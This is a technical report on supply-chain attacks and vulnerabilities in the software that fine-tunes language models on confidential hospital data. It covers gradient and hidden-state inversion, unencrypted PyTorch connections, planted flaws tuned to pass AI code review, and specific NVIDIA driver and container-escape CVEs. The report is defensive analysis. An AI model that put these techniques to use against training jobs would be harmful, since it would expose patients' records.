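# Supply-chain attacks and vulnerabilities in the software that trains AI models on confidential data

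## The parties, the data and the software involved in training

Training software is the code that turns a collection of text into a working language model. It has to read the text even when the text is confidential, as patient records and bank correspondence are, so the text's confidentiality depends on how the code behaves. Many people write this code. Chip makers supply firmware and drivers, open-source projects supply training frameworks and the smaller packages they depend on, and the team running the job adds its own script. Together with the scheduler that assigns jobs to machines, this code makes up the training stack.

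Code in the stack can expose records in two ways. It may contain a vulnerability, an accidental flaw that an attacker can exploit. Or an attacker may have put malicious code into it before its users received it, which is a supply-chain attack. Widely used machine-learning packages have had both problems since 2022. A hospital or bank that lets a model train on its records therefore needs some reason to trust software that it did not write and mostly has never looked at.

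### The parties

Hospitals often lack the machine-learning expertise to train models on their patient data, and the technology companies that have this expertise lack the data. *Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning* (Chen, Dethise and colleagues, 2024) starts from this mismatch. This report uses the following example of it throughout. A hospital has one million clinical notes of about 2 kB each, 2 GB in all, and wants a model that can draft discharge letters. It hires a software company to fine-tune an existing model, which means continuing the model's training on the notes. The model has 7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them. The company rents 16 GPUs, the processors that do the arithmetic, in two of a cloud operator's servers.

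The hospital is the data owner, which here means the party responsible for the records. In Europe, as Chen and colleagues note, the patients typically still count as the owners of their data. The hospital has a duty to keep that data confidential. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *What Is Security Engineering?* (2020) defines confidentiality as an obligation to protect someone else's secrets, and gives the duty of hospital staff towards patients as an example. The hospital can read and alter every note, but it can see little of what happens on the rented machines.

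The software company is the model developer, which writes or chooses the training code and receives the trained model. Its code needs to read the notes, but its employees don't. Chen and colleagues assume that such code may be malicious and may, for instance, write private data to storage. Bing, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *INTCC*, also treat the developer as an adversary. They add that fine-tuning rarely works the first time, so developers watch the error rate, change settings and look at the samples that cause trouble. They therefore issue new instructions after the run has begun, and nobody can approve those in advance. The developers in both papers also regard their code as a trade secret, which limits what the hospital can ask to see.

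The cloud operator controls the physical servers, the host operating system and the hypervisor, which divides a server into virtual machines. Without special hardware protection, an operator could copy the memory of a running job. Bing and colleagues list memory dumps and eavesdropping on the connections between chips among the attacks that a defence must counter.

Neither paper lists software suppliers among the parties, though their code runs closest to the data. *Large Language Model Supply Chain* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes the supply chain as a network of components (computing resources, tools, datasets, models and applications) connected by dependencies, through which a fault in one component can spread to others. A dependency is a package that another package needs to run, and a transitive dependency is one that a package needs indirectly, through another package. A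 supplier ordinarily sees none of the hospital's notes, but it can change the code that reads them, and a single release changes that code for every customer who installs it.

### One note's path through the run

A hospital might upload a note about a patient with heart failure to the operator's storage. If the hospital encrypts the file first and keeps the key, the storage software holds only encrypted data. Many storage services instead encrypt files for the customer with keys that the operator manages, so the storage software handles the readable note whenever it saves or delivers the file.

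The data loader fetches the file, decrypts it and shuffles the plain text in with other notes. The loader is usually part of PyTorch, a widely used open-source training framework, or of a companion package. Loaders often save a prepared copy on the server's own disk to avoid repeating the work, which leaves a second readable version that the hospital may not know about.

Next, the tokenizer cuts the note into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each with a number from a fixed list. English text has roughly four characters per token, so 2 kB of it becomes about 500 numbers. The list for an open-weight model is public, so anyone can look up the numbers and restore the text, which makes a tokenized record as sensitive as the original.

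The numbers are now in the server's main memory, where the Linux kernel and any program with administrator rights can read them. Slurm and Kubernetes, two common cluster schedulers, each run an agent with such rights on every server. These agents don't need the note, but they can access it. Kubernetes also has a standard command for opening a session inside a running job. Bing and colleagues report that Confidential Containers, a project for running protected jobs in the cloud, disables that command in production. Ray, which spreads Python programs over many machines, handles the data more directly, because the text passes through Ray's own processes when a developer uses it to prepare data.

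PyTorch moves the numbers onto a GPU by calling CUDA, NVIDIA's software for general computing on its chips. CUDA works through a driver in the operating system's kernel. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of NVIDIA's protected GPU mode, found that transfers between processor and GPU take several distinct paths, each with its own mechanism and data format. Because the driver has kernel privileges, a malicious one could also read notes that were never sent to the GPU.

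Inside the GPU, the model turns each token into a long list of numbers, its hidden state, and recomputes that list layer by layer. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, for the standard design of language model with random starting parameters and ordinary training, two different inputs produce different hidden states with probability one. The hidden states therefore still distinguish the note from any other input, although they look nothing like text. The proof excludes deliberate exceptions, such as a model given identical entries for two tokens, and does not cover rounding to coarse values.

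They also built a method for recovering the input text from hidden states. A hidden state at a given position depends only on the tokens up to that point. Someone who has the states of one layer and the model's parameters can try every token in the vocabulary as the first one, keep the one whose state matches, and repeat this for each later position. For a 500-token note and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, this takes at most 16 million trials and recovers the exact text. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) reports that the remaining difficulty is computational, since only one text matches the states. Code on the GPU has both the states and the parameters, so it effectively has access to the notes.

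Common training methods need around 16 bytes per parameter, or 112 GB for this model, which is more than the 80 GB on many data-centre GPUs. Libraries such as DeepSpeed and Megatron-LM therefore divide the work among several GPUs. In the hospital's run, each GPU processes different notes and computes a gradient, which has one number per parameter and shows which way to adjust it. A collective-communication library then combines the gradients. NVIDIA's is NCCL, which the company says works both within a server and between servers. With the work divided this way, NCCL carries gradients and parameters but no text. Megatron-LM can also split the model itself, so that several GPUs work on the same note. NCCL then passes hidden states between them, and sometimes the token numbers too.

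How much of a note survives in a gradient depends on how many notes went into it. Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, use a relation that holds in the model's attention layers:

gradient of a weight matrix = Zᵀ × (error signal)

Here Z has one row for each token and d columns, where d is the width of the model. If the number of tokens T is smaller than d, then under a mild condition the gradient reveals the exact space that contains all the rows of Z, and an attacker can search for tokens that fit it. Models with 7 billion parameters typically have d = 4,096. Eight notes of 500 tokens contain 4,000 tokens, just under this limit, so this method works on the gradient that one GPU computes from eight or fewer such notes. If the gradients of 16 GPUs with one note each are summed, T is 8,000, which is above the limit.

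Summing gradients still gives weak protection. Li and Li (2026), in *SOMP*, reconstructed text from the combined gradient of 16 film reviews, each up to 512 tokens long, on a 6-billion-parameter model. On a scale where 100 means identical text, their method scored 76, against 32 for DAGER, the strongest earlier method they tested. They also recovered meaningful text from 128 reviews at once. Both studies assume that the attacker knows the model's current parameters and sees complete gradients, and Kalikman and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the number and length of the texts. An outsider would struggle to meet these conditions, but NCCL meets them easily because it runs inside the training job. Kalikman and colleagues also added random noise to the gradients and, at low noise levels, recovered more than 70 percent of the words. Adding noise does not by itself guarantee differential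 privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can change a computation's output. Li and Li left a full test of that defence to later work.

According to PyTorch's *Security Policy*, the framework's distributed features send messages unencrypted and accept connections from anywhere, so anyone with access to the network between the two servers can run code with the privileges of the training job. Those privileges include reading the files, so an attacker would not need to reconstruct notes from gradients. NCCL offers optional encryption, but NVIDIA's documentation limits it to ordinary socket connections. The encryption does not cover InfiniBand, the fast network that many clusters use between servers, or NVLink, which joins GPUs within a server.

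During training, PyTorch, DeepSpeed or Megatron-LM periodically saves a checkpoint, a file with the model's weights (its parameters) and the state of training. Unless the training code is malicious, the checkpoint contains no notes as such, though the PyTorch policy warns that people can sometimes recover training data from the weights, especially if the model has learned its examples too closely. Chen and colleagues point out that malicious training code could embed private data in the model. At two bytes per parameter, the weights alone take 14 GB, seven times the size of the hospital's whole collection, and the developer is entitled to take the checkpoint away.

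The last place the data can end up is in the logs. A normal log line holds a step number and an average error, which reveal almost nothing about a patient. But when a run misbehaves, developers want to see the sample that caused it, and a crash report can contain a copy of memory, including patients' notes. Many teams send their logs to an outside monitoring service.

### Why encryption does not settle the matter

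Data owners commonly ask whether their data is encrypted at rest (on the disk) and in transit (on the network). Both measures are worth having because they stop someone who steals a disk or taps a cable from reading the data. But they don't protect it from the data loader, which must have the key to do its work, or from other code that runs with the same privileges. Even Chen and colleagues' system, which keeps every dataset encrypted in storage, has to decrypt the data for training.

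Homomorphic encryption allows arithmetic on encrypted data, and secure multi-party computation splits the data among several machines so that no single one can read it. Chen and colleagues judge that both require too much computation and communication for anything beyond small datasets and models. A model of 7 billion parameters is too large by that standard. A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that decrypts data only behind a hardware barrier and can issue a signed report of the software loaded there, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains. The barrier keeps the operator from reading the notes, but the training software runs inside it and can read them.

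### The trusted computing base

A component's ability to read the notes matters more than whether it normally does. The table shows both for the hospital's run, without special hardware protection.

| Component | What it normally handles | What it could reach if malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Storage service, hospital holds the key | Encrypted file | Encrypted file |
| Data loader, tokenizer | Readable notes | All notes |
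| Linux kernel, agent of Slurm or Kubernetes | Memory and job management | All notes |
| GPU driver, CUDA | Tokens, hidden states | All notes |
| DeepSpeed, Megatron-LM | Tokens, gradients, weights | All notes |
| NCCL | Gradients, weights | All notes |
| Network equipment between the servers | Gradients, control messages | All notes, by way of PyTorch's open connections |
| Log collector without administrator rights | Error figures, crash reports | Whatever the job writes to its logs |

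The right-hand column hardly varies, even though NCCL and the tokenizer have different jobs, because both run in the same process as the data loader. Ordinary operating systems put no barrier between libraries within one process.

The trusted computing base is the set of components on which a system's protection depends. The glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* from NIST, the US standards agency, defines it as the "totality of protection mechanisms within a computer system" that enforce a security policy, including hardware, firmware and software. This definition suits a system in which a small core enforces the policy and the applications are outside it. It fits a training job badly because a tokenizer is not a protection mechanism, yet a malicious one could leak all the data. A more precise definition is that a component belongs to the trusted computing base for the confidentiality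 of the data if some possible behavior of that component would break confidentiality even when every other component works as intended.

Under this test, whether a component is inside or outside depends on how the system is arranged as well as on the component itself. The storage service is outside while the hospital holds the key, but inside once the operator holds it. If two independent barriers can each stop a leak alone, both are outside, because the failure of just one cannot cause a breach. Hardware isolation moves the host operating system outside, but Bing and colleagues observe that current protected virtual machines keep the guest operating system and the whole application stack inside.

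Red Hat's *What is a Trusted Computing Base?* (2021) calls each added component "an added single point of failure". As an illustration, if the hospital could be 99.9 percent sure of each of 200 components, and its doubts about them were independent, the chance that at least one was bad would still be 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18 percent.

In computer security, calling a component "trusted" means only that people depend on it, which misleads people because the word is praise in everyday speech. Gollmann (2006) writes in *Why Trust is Bad for Security* that trusted components "are those that can hurt you", whereas in the 1980s "trustworthy" components were those that came with evidence that they would not. In *What Is Security Engineering?*, Anderson describes an intelligence officer caught selling keys to a foreign diplomat as trusted but not trustworthy.

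Anderson and Gollmann differ slightly on what "trustworthy" means. Anderson calls a component trustworthy if it won't fail, whether or not anyone can establish that. Gollmann ties the word to evidence, as does Schneider (2007), who requires a trustworthy system to do what users expect and nothing else, and to come with a "compelling basis to believe" that it does. The hospital can only use the definition based on evidence. NCCL may well be flawless, but if the hospital has no grounds for thinking so, then for its purposes NCCL is trusted but not trustworthy.

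### Vulnerabilities and supply-chain attacks

Writers on AI security do not always distinguish accidental flaws from deliberate attacks. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists both malicious model files and unsafe deserialization as "vulnerabilities". Deserialization turns a stored file back into program objects, and in some formats it can run code hidden in the file. A loader that runs such code has a weakness, which an attacker exploits by supplying a malicious file. Deleting the file stops that attacker, but fixing the loader also stops others from exploiting the same weakness.

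PyTorch's open connections are a deliberate, documented design choice, made for speed and meant for private networks. The project's policy explicitly excludes them from what it counts as vulnerabilities. Anderson defines a vulnerability more broadly, as any property of a system or its environment that a threat could turn into a security failure. Under that definition, the open connections are a vulnerability wherever the network is shared. A hospital that asks only for a list of known vulnerabilities would miss this risk.

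Accidents and attacks are harder to tell apart when someone plants a flaw that looks like a mistake. Suppose a volunteer contributes a faster file reader to a data-loading library. The new code works, but it omits a check on the length of a field, and an attacker who can supply a specially made file could use the gap to take over the process. Honest programmers often leave out such checks, and their code could be identical to the planted version, so examining the code could not reveal whether the omission was deliberate. A deliberate omission is both a vulnerability, because an attacker could exploit it, and a supply-chain attack, because someone planted it.

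Whether a flaw was planted or accidental still has practical consequences. An honest mistake may go unnoticed for years, but at least one person knows about a planted flaw on the day of release. If the maintainers learn that a flaw was planted, they have to review everything else the volunteer contributed, which they would be unlikely to do after an honest mistake. Unlike openly malicious code, a planted flaw lets the attacker claim it was a mistake if anyone finds it. But it does nothing until someone sends it the right file, so the attacker needs a way into the hospital's training run as well as a way to get the notes out. Openly malicious code in the same library would already be in place and would need only the way out.

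The hospital will seldom learn whether the volunteer left out the length check by mistake or on purpose. Vetting the contributor's identity or apparent motives would not help much, because this volunteer has a real name, a useful patch and a plausible excuse. To catch the flaw, someone would have to notice that the length check is missing.

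## Whether the code can be reviewed

Code review alone cannot give a hospital the grounds it needs for trusting every component in its trusted computing base. Reading the code is the most direct way to get those grounds, and to notice a flaw such as a missing length check. If the hospital could read its whole training stack, or pay someone to, it might need no other reason to trust it. The simple argument against relying on review is that the stack is too large to read, its suppliers change it before a reviewer could finish, and parts of it are closed. The claims about size and speed are weaker than they look, but the conclusion holds.

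Training jobs usually run without an independent barrier around them, so failing to review one small package leaves the confidential notes as exposed as failing to review PyTorch. With such a barrier, weaker grounds for trusting the code inside would be enough.

Reading the source code is a direct check because it covers everything the code could do, whereas a test shows only what the code did with the inputs tried. The file reader with the planted flaw would pass any test that used only ordinary files. A supplier's good reputation is evidence about its people and only indirectly about its code. However, reading the source can miss flaws in the compiled programs the hospital runs, because they may not match the published source.

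### How much code there is

In May 2022, NVIDIA published the source code of its driver's kernel modules, the part that runs inside the operating system's kernel. *NVIDIA Open GPU Kernel Modules Comprehensive Source Code Analysis*, a personal blog article, reports that they contain over 935,000 lines, which is best taken as a rough figure.

OpenNN's *Source lines of code* reports 920,576 lines of C++ and GPU code in PyTorch 2.12.0, excluding tests, third-party code and Python. OpenNN is a smaller rival library, so its developers have an incentive to make PyTorch look large, but they used a standard counting tool and list the directories they counted. Factory's automatically generated *PyTorch overview* reports about 570,000 lines of Python.

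NCCL seems to have no comparable published count, and a count would understate the work of reviewing it. *Demystifying NCCL* (Hu, Shen et al., 2025), co-written by several NVIDIA engineers, notes that the library is open source and its interface is documented, but that its internal design "remains largely opaque".

A developer chooses only a few packages directly. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), a study of the inner workings of language models, lists 24 open-source libraries and tools, each of which can bring in others. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) traces these dependencies for 48 open-source projects with documented production use, covering data collection, training, serving and the underlying infrastructure. The projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies but install 11,508 packages. The projects contain 82.6 million lines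 of code, and the packages add another 309 million, nearly four times as many. The count omits GPU drivers and the indirect dependencies of C and C++ projects. But a fine-tuning run needs only some of the 48 projects, so the hospital's total is far below the combined 392 million lines.

Anyone planning a review also needs to know how the packages depend on one another. Hu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain*, searched PyPI and NPM, the main public registries for Python and JavaScript packages, with keywords such as "LLM" and "Transformer". The search returned 54,393 packages. A language model sorted them by description, and people reviewed the uncertain cases. This left 13,486 packages, of which 1,058 were training and fine-tuning frameworks. In a manual check of 270 packages, 94.8 percent had been sorted correctly. The researchers then drew a graph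 of the 28,704 dependencies among the packages.

Packages are spread very unevenly across the graph's 2,571 dependency trees. Half of the trees contain only two packages, while the 100 largest hold about 77 percent of all packages. A few packages are hubs with many direct dependents. The data-analysis library pandas has 1,864, and transformers, a library for loading and fine-tuning models, has 1,043.

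The same team collected 7,151 vulnerability records from two public databases and from huntr, a platform that pays people for finding flaws in AI software. Removing duplicates and records about unrelated packages left 180 vulnerabilities, 148 of them from huntr. On average, a vulnerability could affect 8.3 packages directly, 142.1 at one further step and 237.8 at the step after that. The medians were only 3, 5 and 31, so a few packages that many others depend on account for most of the potential effect. These counts are upper limits, because a flaw does harm only where the dependent package calls the faulty code.

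One thorough review of a hub such as transformers would benefit the more than a thousand packages that depend on it, and many data owners could share the cost. But the number of dependents measures how many projects a flaw could reach, and the hospital is concerned with only one project. It cannot skip reviewing an obscure package in that project just because no other project uses it.

Few academic papers on supply-chain risks for language models study training frameworks. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) surveyed this literature in *Lifting the Veil on Composition, Risks, and Mitigations* and found 218 papers on data, models, prompts and code libraries, but only 11 on hosting and hardware platforms and 8 on the toolchain, which includes training frameworks.

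### What a review would cost

Suppose a careful reviewer costs $100 an hour and reads 200 lines an hour for 1,500 hours a year, or 300,000 lines a year. Suppose too that the hospital's run installs 200 packages besides PyTorch, each with about 27,000 lines, the average for the indirectly installed packages in Cesarano and Monperrus's stack. A reviewer who reads half as fast would double the cost.

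| Code | Lines | Reviewer-years | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's open kernel modules | 935,000 | 3.1 | $0.5 million |
| PyTorch, C++ and GPU code | 921,000 | 3.1 | $0.5 million |
| PyTorch, Python | 570,000 | 1.9 | $0.3 million |
| 200 other packages | 5,400,000 | 18.0 | $2.7 million |
| Total | 7,826,000 | 26.1 | $3.9 million |

The total leaves out NCCL, the Linux kernel and the cluster scheduler. One hospital would not spend $3.9 million to check the software for a model that drafts discharge letters, but a large bank could, and so could fifty hospitals together. Reviewing the full 392 million lines would cost about $196 million at these rates, which is too much for one data owner but within reach of the AI industry. If fifty hospitals shared a review, though, most of them would be relying on a report by strangers and would need some reason to trust them.

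Suppliers keep changing the code while it is being reviewed. PyTorch 2.10 appeared in January 2026, and 2.12 followed within the year. The registry data of Hu, Nie and colleagues covers 123,992 versions of 10,354 Python packages, or about 12 per package. Their graph lists version 4.49.0 of transformers, whereas *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026), a study of filters for harmful content, used version 5.14.1. Even if each of the hospital's 200 packages had only four releases a year, the hospital would get about three new releases every working day.

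A large enough team could review the hospital's stack and keep up with changes to it. Two reviewers would need 13 years to read the stack once, and by then hardly anyone would run the code they had started with. A team of 26 would finish in a year, and after that reviewers could read only the lines that change. If suppliers change a tenth of the code each year, reading the roughly 783,000 changed lines would take 2.6 reviewers and cost $390,000 a year in total. If suppliers change three tenths, it would take nearly eight reviewers and cost $1.2 million a year.

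Reading only the changes is less reliable than it appears from these figures. For example, a function in one file may rely on another file to check the length of a field. A programmer who moves or removes that check makes the function unsafe without editing the function itself. To notice this, the reviewer also has to know the unchanged code, and the estimate does not include the time needed to learn it.

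### Why the layers change together

Much of the change comes from trying to make training faster, because renting GPUs is expensive. New generations of GPUs offer faster ways to do training arithmetic, often using number formats with fewer bits. Storing a weight in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the data the GPU moves to read it.

Using a new format requires changes at every level. Programmers write new GPU programs, which are also called kernels but are unrelated to the operating system's kernel. They need a version of CUDA that can compile those programs for the new chip. That version needs a recent enough driver, and the driver needs matching firmware. PyTorch also needs new code to call the GPU programs at the right moment.

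Versions are tied most closely at the bottom of the stack, between the driver and the GPU's firmware. In the examples in NVIDIA's *GSP Firmware*, the firmware has a version number of the same form as the driver's, 575.64. Patchew's *gpu* (2025) records that developers wrote a new open-source Linux driver for NVIDIA chips against one firmware release, 570.144. New hardware can also force a change of software. NVIDIA offers both open and proprietary versions of its kernel modules, but says that GPUs of the Blackwell generation and later work only with the open ones. If the hospital had approved a stack with the proprietary modules and its cloud operator then switched to Blackwell GPUs, the approval would no longer cover the driver, the firmware or the versions of CUDA and PyTorch built for the new chips.

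Layers higher in the software stack depend less strictly on each other's versions. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* used PyTorch 2.10 and *Unread or Unenforced?* used PyTorch 2.11, both with CUDA 12.8 and the same model of GPU. *TTrace* (2025), a study of errors in distributed training, used PyTorch 2.4.1 with CUDA 12.4. A developer can therefore keep one layer at the same version for a release or two while upgrading another, but not indefinitely.

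Freezing everything at once is more practical. *Unread or Unenforced?* fixed the exact version of every transitive dependency in a lockfile, a list that the installer has to follow, and stored a fingerprint of the list with each result. This kind of lockfile covers packages but not the driver and firmware, which the cloud operator usually chooses. Many developers also start from a ready-made container image, a bundle of system software and libraries, from NVIDIA's registry. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that when NVIDIA patches the image, every job built on it changes. A hospital that manages to freeze its whole stack also stops receiving security fixes.

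### The closed parts

The published kernel modules are only the middle layer of NVIDIA's software. Programs use the GPU through libraries that sit above them. According to *Open Source?*, a reader's comment on the Linux news site LWN (cypherpunks2, 2025), several of these libraries have always been closed, including libcuda and libcudart, which programs call to run work on the GPU, and libnvidia-ml, which monitors it. An anonymous comment is weak evidence, but it is consistent with NVIDIA's documentation, according to which the libraries outside the kernel are the same whichever kernel modules a customer installs. Choosing the open modules therefore does not open the libraries.

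The modules sit above the firmware for the GPU System Processor, a small processor on the GPU that handles start-up and management. The same commenter writes that NVIDIA moved low-level control of the GPU into this firmware, which it ships as a binary. Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git* reports that NVIDIA contributed 62 MB of these files to Linux's firmware collection and took the main ones from its proprietary driver. The main compiled component of the open modules is 6.3 MB, according to threedots.ovh, a website with notes on NVIDIA's drivers. Comparing the two sizes exaggerates the closed share, because NVIDIA makes separate firmware files for different GPU designs and each GPU needs only some of them.

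Specialists can study a binary by translating it back into processor instructions, but this is much slower than reading source code. The proprietary modules are even harder to study because NVIDIA disguises the names inside them.

The model developer's script, a trade secret, is also closed, and Bing and colleagues assume that developers will refuse to show it even to an independent auditor. In principle, NVIDIA or the developer could let an auditor review its code under a confidentiality agreement, but the hospital would have to rely on the auditor's word because it still could not see the code.

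### AI agents as reviewers

The cost estimate assumes human reviewers, but AI agents can now read code for far less. AI Central's *Examine Your Assumptions* (2026) describes how depthfirst, a security startup, ran an agent over FFmpeg, a video library with 1.5 million lines of code. The agent found 21 previously unknown vulnerabilities, some dating from 2003, for about $1,000 of computing. At that price per line, the hospital's 7.8 million lines would cost about $5,200 to read, compared with $3.9 million for human reviewers, and a year's changes would cost about $500. For open source code, the size of the stack and its rate of change are no longer much of an obstacle to reading it.

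The agents also find real flaws. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), the AI company Anthropic describes scanning more than 1,000 open-source projects with its model Claude Mythos Preview. By May the model had listed 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated the severity of 6,202 as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed 1,587 (90.6 percent) as real but rated only 1,094 as high or critical.

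Fixing the flaws is much slower. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 projects and knew of patches for 629, about 12 percent. The security writer Bruce Schneier had already found the low number of patches odd in June, and he objected in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that Anthropic asked for trust while withholding the details. Anthropic says that publishing details before a patch exists would endanger users, and it releases them once the disclosure period ends. The security firm VulnCheck examined the published findings and counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

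Open-source projects are short of people who can check security reports and write fixes. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, now gets as many as 70 security reports and enquiries a month, up from about nine in 2025. The project says in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People* that 43 of just over 400 reports in 12 months led to a published vulnerability, and that the others took about as much expert attention. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft sorted thousands of raw findings themselves and cut them to 99 checked reports for six projects.

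The hospital's developer can patch its own copy of an open-source package without waiting for the maintainers, but it would then have to reapply its patches to every later release. Anthropic reports that customers used another of its models to fix more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, and attributes the speed largely to companies fixing their own code.

If an agent read the hospital's whole stack, found 300 flaws and helped to fix them all, the code would be better. Attackers have similar agents, so the flaws a defender's agent finds are probably the ones an attacker's agent would find first. According to AI Central, researchers using an OpenAI model discovered two serious flaws in the programming language PHP in August, and another team using a Google model found the same flaws days later.

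The hospital cannot tell from the 300 fixes how many flaws are left. Anthropic's 90.6 percent is the share of checked reports that were right, not the share of flaws that were reported. The second share can be much lower, as Firefox shows. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Anthropic model. Most of the 271 were presumably already in version 148, so the earlier review must have missed most of them, and nothing in its results would have shown that.

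Two independent reviews of the same code allow a rough estimate. Biologists count fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next:

total flaws ≈ (found by A × found by B) / found by both

If agent A finds 60 flaws, agent B finds 50, and 30 are the same, the estimated total is 60 × 50 / 30, or 100. Together they have found 80, so about 20 remain. If only 5 are the same, the estimate rises to 600, of which they have found 105. The formula assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find and that the agents find them independently. Language models with similar training probably find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones, which inflates the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

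Agents also need to know what counts as a flaw. A crash is easy to recognize and reproduce, and Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) counts every distinct crash among its unchecked findings. A line that copies a patient's note into an error log does not cause a crash, and the developer may have put it there on purpose. The hospital would have to ask an agent whether any path through the code can send a note outside the training job. Agents can try to answer that question, but counts of vulnerabilities in browsers and video libraries do not measure how well they answer it.

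Deliberate flaws are even harder to find, because the person who plants one can prepare for the review. The volunteer with the faster file reader could run the same agent on the patch before submitting it, and rewrite the code until the agent found nothing wrong.

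## Accidental flaws at each layer of the stack

Accidental flaws in the training stack can expose the hospital's notes as fully as planted ones. In 2025 and 2026, researchers and suppliers disclosed serious flaws in NVIDIA's GPU driver, in the software that connects containers to GPUs, in several training frameworks and in the scheduler Ray. Many could let an attacker read every note on a server, but the attacker first needs a way to reach the flaw, such as running a job on the same machine or persuading the developer to load a file. Confirmed attacks so far have mostly hit services that accept commands over a network.

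### CVE numbers and severity scores

Security researchers refer to a known flaw by its CVE number, which comes from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public list that the US non-profit MITRE runs. The year in the number is usually the year someone reserved it, and publication can come much later. NVIDIA reserved the number for one flaw in Megatron-LM in April 2025 and published the flaw in March 2026, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-33247* (2026). Large suppliers such as NVIDIA write the records for their own products, including the severity scores.

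The scores come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. Scores from 7.0 count as high and scores from 9.0 as critical. In version 3.1, the formula for a flaw whose damage stays within the faulty component is:

score = 6.42 × damage + 8.22 × route × difficulty × privileges × user action

Damage is about 0.915 if the attacker can read everything the component handles, alter it and shut the component down. The other values rise with the ease of the attack. Route is 0.85 for an attack over the internet, 0.62 for one from a neighbouring network and 0.55 for one that needs access to the machine itself. If an attacker with local access and an ordinary account (0.62) can do this much damage through an easy attack (0.77) without anyone else's help (0.85), the damage term is 5.873 and the ease-of-attack term is 1.835. CVSS rounds their total up to 7.8. If the damage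 can spread beyond the faulty component, a variant of the formula gives 8.8.

CVSS gives a lower score to attacks that need local access because running a program on someone else's machine is usually hard, but a shared cluster exists to run its users' programs. The attack that scores 8.8 would score 9.9 if it worked over the internet. For a cluster that accepts any paying customer, the higher score is closer to the real risk.

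### GPU drivers

NVIDIA published a bulletin about its GPU drivers on 19 May 2026. TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* counts 14 flaws in it, and Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in NVIDIA GPU Display Drivers* (2026) counts 15. The most severe, CVE-2026-24187, is a use-after-free, in which a program frees a piece of memory but keeps using the old address. If an attacker gets other data into that memory, the program uses the attacker's data as if it were its own. Another flaw, CVE-2026-24190, comes from a missing permission check. It could give a user improper access to GPU resources, according to stack.watch's *GPU Resource Leak in NVIDIA Display Driver Kernel Mode Layer* (2026).

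MITRE's *CVE-2026-24187* (2026) gives the use-after-free a score of 8.8. An attacker can exploit it with only an ordinary account or job on a server with an affected driver. The driver's kernel modules have access to the whole machine, so an attacker who took them over could read the notes in main memory as well as the data on the GPUs. Virtual machines reduce the danger, because each has its own kernel and driver. But the flaw also affects NVIDIA's Virtual GPU Manager, which runs outside the virtual machines and divides a GPU among them.

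If the hospital's run fills both rented servers, no other customer can attack it from a neighbouring GPU, but an earlier customer could have used the driver flaw to leave a program behind on the host. The flaw also matters within the run. A small monitoring program with its own restricted account normally can't read the notes, but it might be able to use the faulty driver to give itself access.

Two organisations that coordinate shared computing for researchers warned their members. EGI's *HIGH risk Nvidia driver vulnerabilities* (2026) called for urgent action on machines open to unprivileged users, such as the worker nodes of a computing grid. OSG's *HIGH NVIDIA GPU Display Drivers Multiple Vulnerabilities* (2026) told operators to prioritise shared GPU machines and systems that run outside software. Cybersecurity Help rated every flaw in the bulletin as low, presumably because they all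 need local access. A hospital relying on this general rating could conclude that its operator had no reason to hurry.

Local access also confused a company that maintains GPU servers for a financial-sector customer. It asked in *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, whether it had to install the patch on a network with no outside connection. The isolation keeps outsiders away from the servers and makes it hard to send data out, but it does not stop a program already inside a job, such as code from a hijacked package, from using the flaw. Three of the seven server groups the company listed had driver versions that MITRE's record marks as affected. A fourth had version 575.57.08, from a branch that the record does not mention.

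### Containers

Developers usually deliver training software in containers. A container has its own files and its own view of the running programs, but it shares the host's kernel. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit connects containers to the driver and the GPUs. To do this, part of the toolkit runs on the host with root privileges, the highest in Linux.

Researchers at the security company Wiz found a way out of such containers and reported it through the Pwn2Own hacking contest in May 2025. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains that the toolkit started a privileged helper program with each container and let it inherit settings from the container's image. Settings in a malicious image could make the helper load the attacker's code. The attacker would then control the host and could read the data of every other customer on it. NVIDIA listed the flaw as CVE-2025-23266, with a severity score of 9.0. The attack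 works even if the host can't be reached from the internet, because the malicious settings arrive inside the image.

An attacker therefore has to get a prepared image started on the right server. A customer of a shared GPU service can submit one. Someone attacking the hospital's run from within would have to tamper with the developer's image, and the code in that image can already read the notes. The attacker would still gain from the escape if the hospital had relied on the container to stop code from sending the notes out.

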